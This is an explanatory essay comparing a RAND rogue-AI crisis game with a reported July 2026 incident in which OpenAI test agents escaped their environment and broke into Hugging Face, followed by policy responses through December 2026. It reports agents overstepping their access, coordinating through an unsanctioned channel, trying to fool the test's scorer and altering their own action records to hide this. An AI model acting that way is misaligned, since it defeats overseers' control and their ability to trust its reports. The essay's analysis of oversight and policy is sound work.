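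The players' advice in the first turn depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States might have to act quickly to protect Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A president could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so the players in all four runs wanted a faster way to trace such attacks.

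They also asked for:

- a way to shut down particular machines and networks, worked out with the companies that make them
- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and find out who owned it and whether the attack was an accident
- a better understanding of what a rogue AI might be trying to do
- backups for essential services such as food, finance and health care, and communications that an AI could not tap or block
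- a private channel to the Chinese government for this kind of emergency
- a plan for what to tell the public

Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others pointed out that civilians might also destroy the machines needed to end the crisis.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running its most capable models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses on public products. The agents escaped from their test environment onto the internet and then got into Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

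OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel that OpenAI had not set up for communication, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, most of those 700 joined to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and some altered the records of their own actions to hide this.

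Nobody has reported any injuries or physical damage. Hugging Face detected the intruder and stopped it. OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

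OpenAI was slow to realise it was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July, and it admitted responsibility a day later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel its access credentials and learned that they already had been.

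### The game and the real attack

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Vehicles, robots, water and power systems worldwide | One company's systems and a few accounts elsewhere |
| Deaths | 26 | None reported |
| Agents | Unknown number, still spreading | 700, from a group of 1,200 |
| Time to find out who was responsible | About a week | About a week after the attack peaked |
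| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to fool the test's scorer |
| End | None in sight after two turns | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion |

The real attack was much smaller than the crisis in RAND's game. RAND needed a crisis that would bring the cabinet together, and a break-in at a website for AI researchers would not have done that. The European players' question about when an incident becomes a crisis is therefore more relevant to July 2026 than most of what the American players discussed.

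Robot Insurgency was right about how hard the attack would be to trace and how long that would take. It was less accurate about who would be responsible. The players argued about China, terrorists and a rogue AI, while the real agents belonged to OpenAI, an American company and one of the victim's customers. The delay did little harm in this case, but if 26 people had died, the five days between the announcement and OpenAI's admission would have been long enough for the government to blame the wrong country.

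The players wanted the government to be able to trace such an attack, but the best evidence was in OpenAI's own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Better monitoring at OpenAI would probably have identified the agents sooner than a new government laboratory could have. Company monitoring would not identify an agent built by a criminal, or by a company that kept no records.

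The players had correctly guessed that the experts they needed would mostly work for private companies. Hugging Face began its investigation with its own AI models. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts to study, far more than anyone in the game had, but they didn't publish their analysis until 26 August, six weeks after the attack. OpenAI had also limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, although it traced the build-up to May in its own investigation.

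OpenAI's first explanation of why its models broke into Hugging Face was partly wrong. In July it said they had done so to get the answers to the test, but five weeks later METR and Redwood concluded that the agents no longer needed the answers. Shamir and colleagues had published their report on the European games on 1 July, a week before the attack. One of its main findings was that governments would have to depend on what a developer chose to tell them. The fictional developer in those games had a reason to play down the danger, whereas OpenAI may simply have been mistaken, but the government and the public still had to rely on OpenAI's account for five weeks.

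The attack did not test the rest of the players' list. No one needed emergency food supplies or had to call Beijing. OpenAI itself deactivated the more capable of the two models involved, so it remains unclear whether officials could have shut down an agent that no company controlled.

RAND deserves little credit for prediction. Its scenarios also include a Chinese crash programme, a collapse in employment and an energy crisis in Korea. With so many imagined crises, one was likely to resemble a real event before long. Robot Insurgency is more useful as a list of questions, several of which came up in July.

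### What followed, up to December 2026

Some measures that look like responses to the attack had begun before it. An April opinion article in The Progressive (2026) reported that California already required companies to report AI catastrophes within 15 days, but complained that no government body had the power to do anything about them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* shows that by May the White House was planning safety evaluations of the most advanced models. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a bill on the safety of such models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

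The main events afterwards were:

- **21 July:** OpenAI admits responsibility and announces stricter controls on its research computers "at the cost of research velocity".
- **23 July:** Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and colleagues from both parties introduce a "kill switch" bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
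- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its full report. It says it has improved its monitoring of agents and is isolating its tests more strictly.
- **By 9 September:** OpenAI and Anthropic say that they slowed development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).
- **Around 10 September:** Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, tells OpenAI that his subcommittee plans to investigate its part in the attack, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Three other senators from both parties are working on an AI safety bill.
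- **September:** The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI sign an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors.
- **30 September:** Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI agents. He promises a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).
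- **3 November:** Democrats win control of both houses of Congress, and many promise to investigate AI companies.
- **4 December:** Congress has still not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The changes at OpenAI are the clearest responses, since the company announced them as responses and they address its own failures. The kill-switch bill is harder to classify. Lieu's group introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported it as a reaction to the attack. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find supporters in both parties, so the sponsors had probably been working on it already. If so, the attack gave them a good moment to introduce an existing bill, much as the Exxon Valdez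 spill helped a House bill that was already eight days old.

LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the main motive for the Senate safety bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. If Semafor's unnamed sources are right, his resignation influenced the senators behind the bill more than the break-in at a company by 700 agents. But Coxon's warning would probably have attracted less notice without the earlier break-ins.

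AI mattered to voters in the election, but the results don't show that the attack did. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, and many people dislike data centres for their use of electricity and water. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. The new majority may also find it hard to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

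By December, the incidents had led to a great deal of attention, changes inside companies and a voluntary agreement, but no federal law. They could still lead to one. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill.

### Whether a game shaped any of it

No company or lawmaker seems to have credited a crisis game for anything on the list. This is weak evidence that the games had no influence, because officials often don't say where an idea came from. Many of the RAND players were serving officials who could have taken ideas back to their departments.

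The closest match is the kill switch, because players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a way to shut things down. But they were thinking mainly about robots, vehicles and water systems, whereas the bill covers AI models. The idea also predates the game, since California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a shutdown capability, though the governor vetoed it. The players raised a useful concern that an AI might disable the switch, so some thought it would have to be a physical part of the machine. A bill that required physical switches would be better evidence of RAND's influence.

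The accord's outside auditors resemble what the European players wanted, an independent way to check developers' claims about their models. But the Europeans wanted governments to have that ability, and the accord leaves most of the checking to the companies. Advocates of AI regulation had been asking for audits anyway.

The Canadian workshop and the European games had the best chance of influencing a government because serving officials took part, but there is no sign yet that either changed a policy. The European report was only five months old in December 2026. A good test of its influence would be whether governments adopt something specific, such as a formal definition of when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. No government seems to have adopted one because of the July attack, so if Germany, France or the Netherlands adopted one soon, the games would be a plausible reason.

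### Companies rehearse the backlash

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), they expect the most likely cause to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

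The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would find it hard, because slowing data centre construction could damage the economy and anyone can already download powerful models. According to Axios, the companies know that regulation has no chance of passing for now, but want to shape the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster. They are mainly "racing to educate members of Congress".

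The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. Axios relied mostly on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed only that it holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it did not treat those scenarios as inevitable. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* repeats Axios's account, so it is not an independent source.

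If the report is accurate, the planning resembles the White House's plan to take over *The Day After*, except that the companies are preparing for a real disaster and may have months to get ready. A company that has already explained the subject to lawmakers would also be well placed to contain the issue afterwards, which Birkland found some interest groups try to do.

The companies' planning could still be useful to everyone else. Their staff know more about these systems than anyone in Congress, and legislators who had talked to them beforehand might write better laws in a hurry. But the companies also have a strong interest in which laws pass. An executive rehearsing for a blackout may be planning how to restore power or how to avoid blame, and the Axios report is mostly about avoiding blame.

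Critics of the industry, like the companies themselves, expect a disaster to create a brief opportunity to change the law, and they want their proposals ready before it happens. The Progressive article, published three months before the attack on Hugging Face, called for "prepared legislation on the shelf" that Congress could pass as soon as a crisis made it possible. It also argued that the government should be able to shut down a dangerous AI immediately, without weeks of debate.
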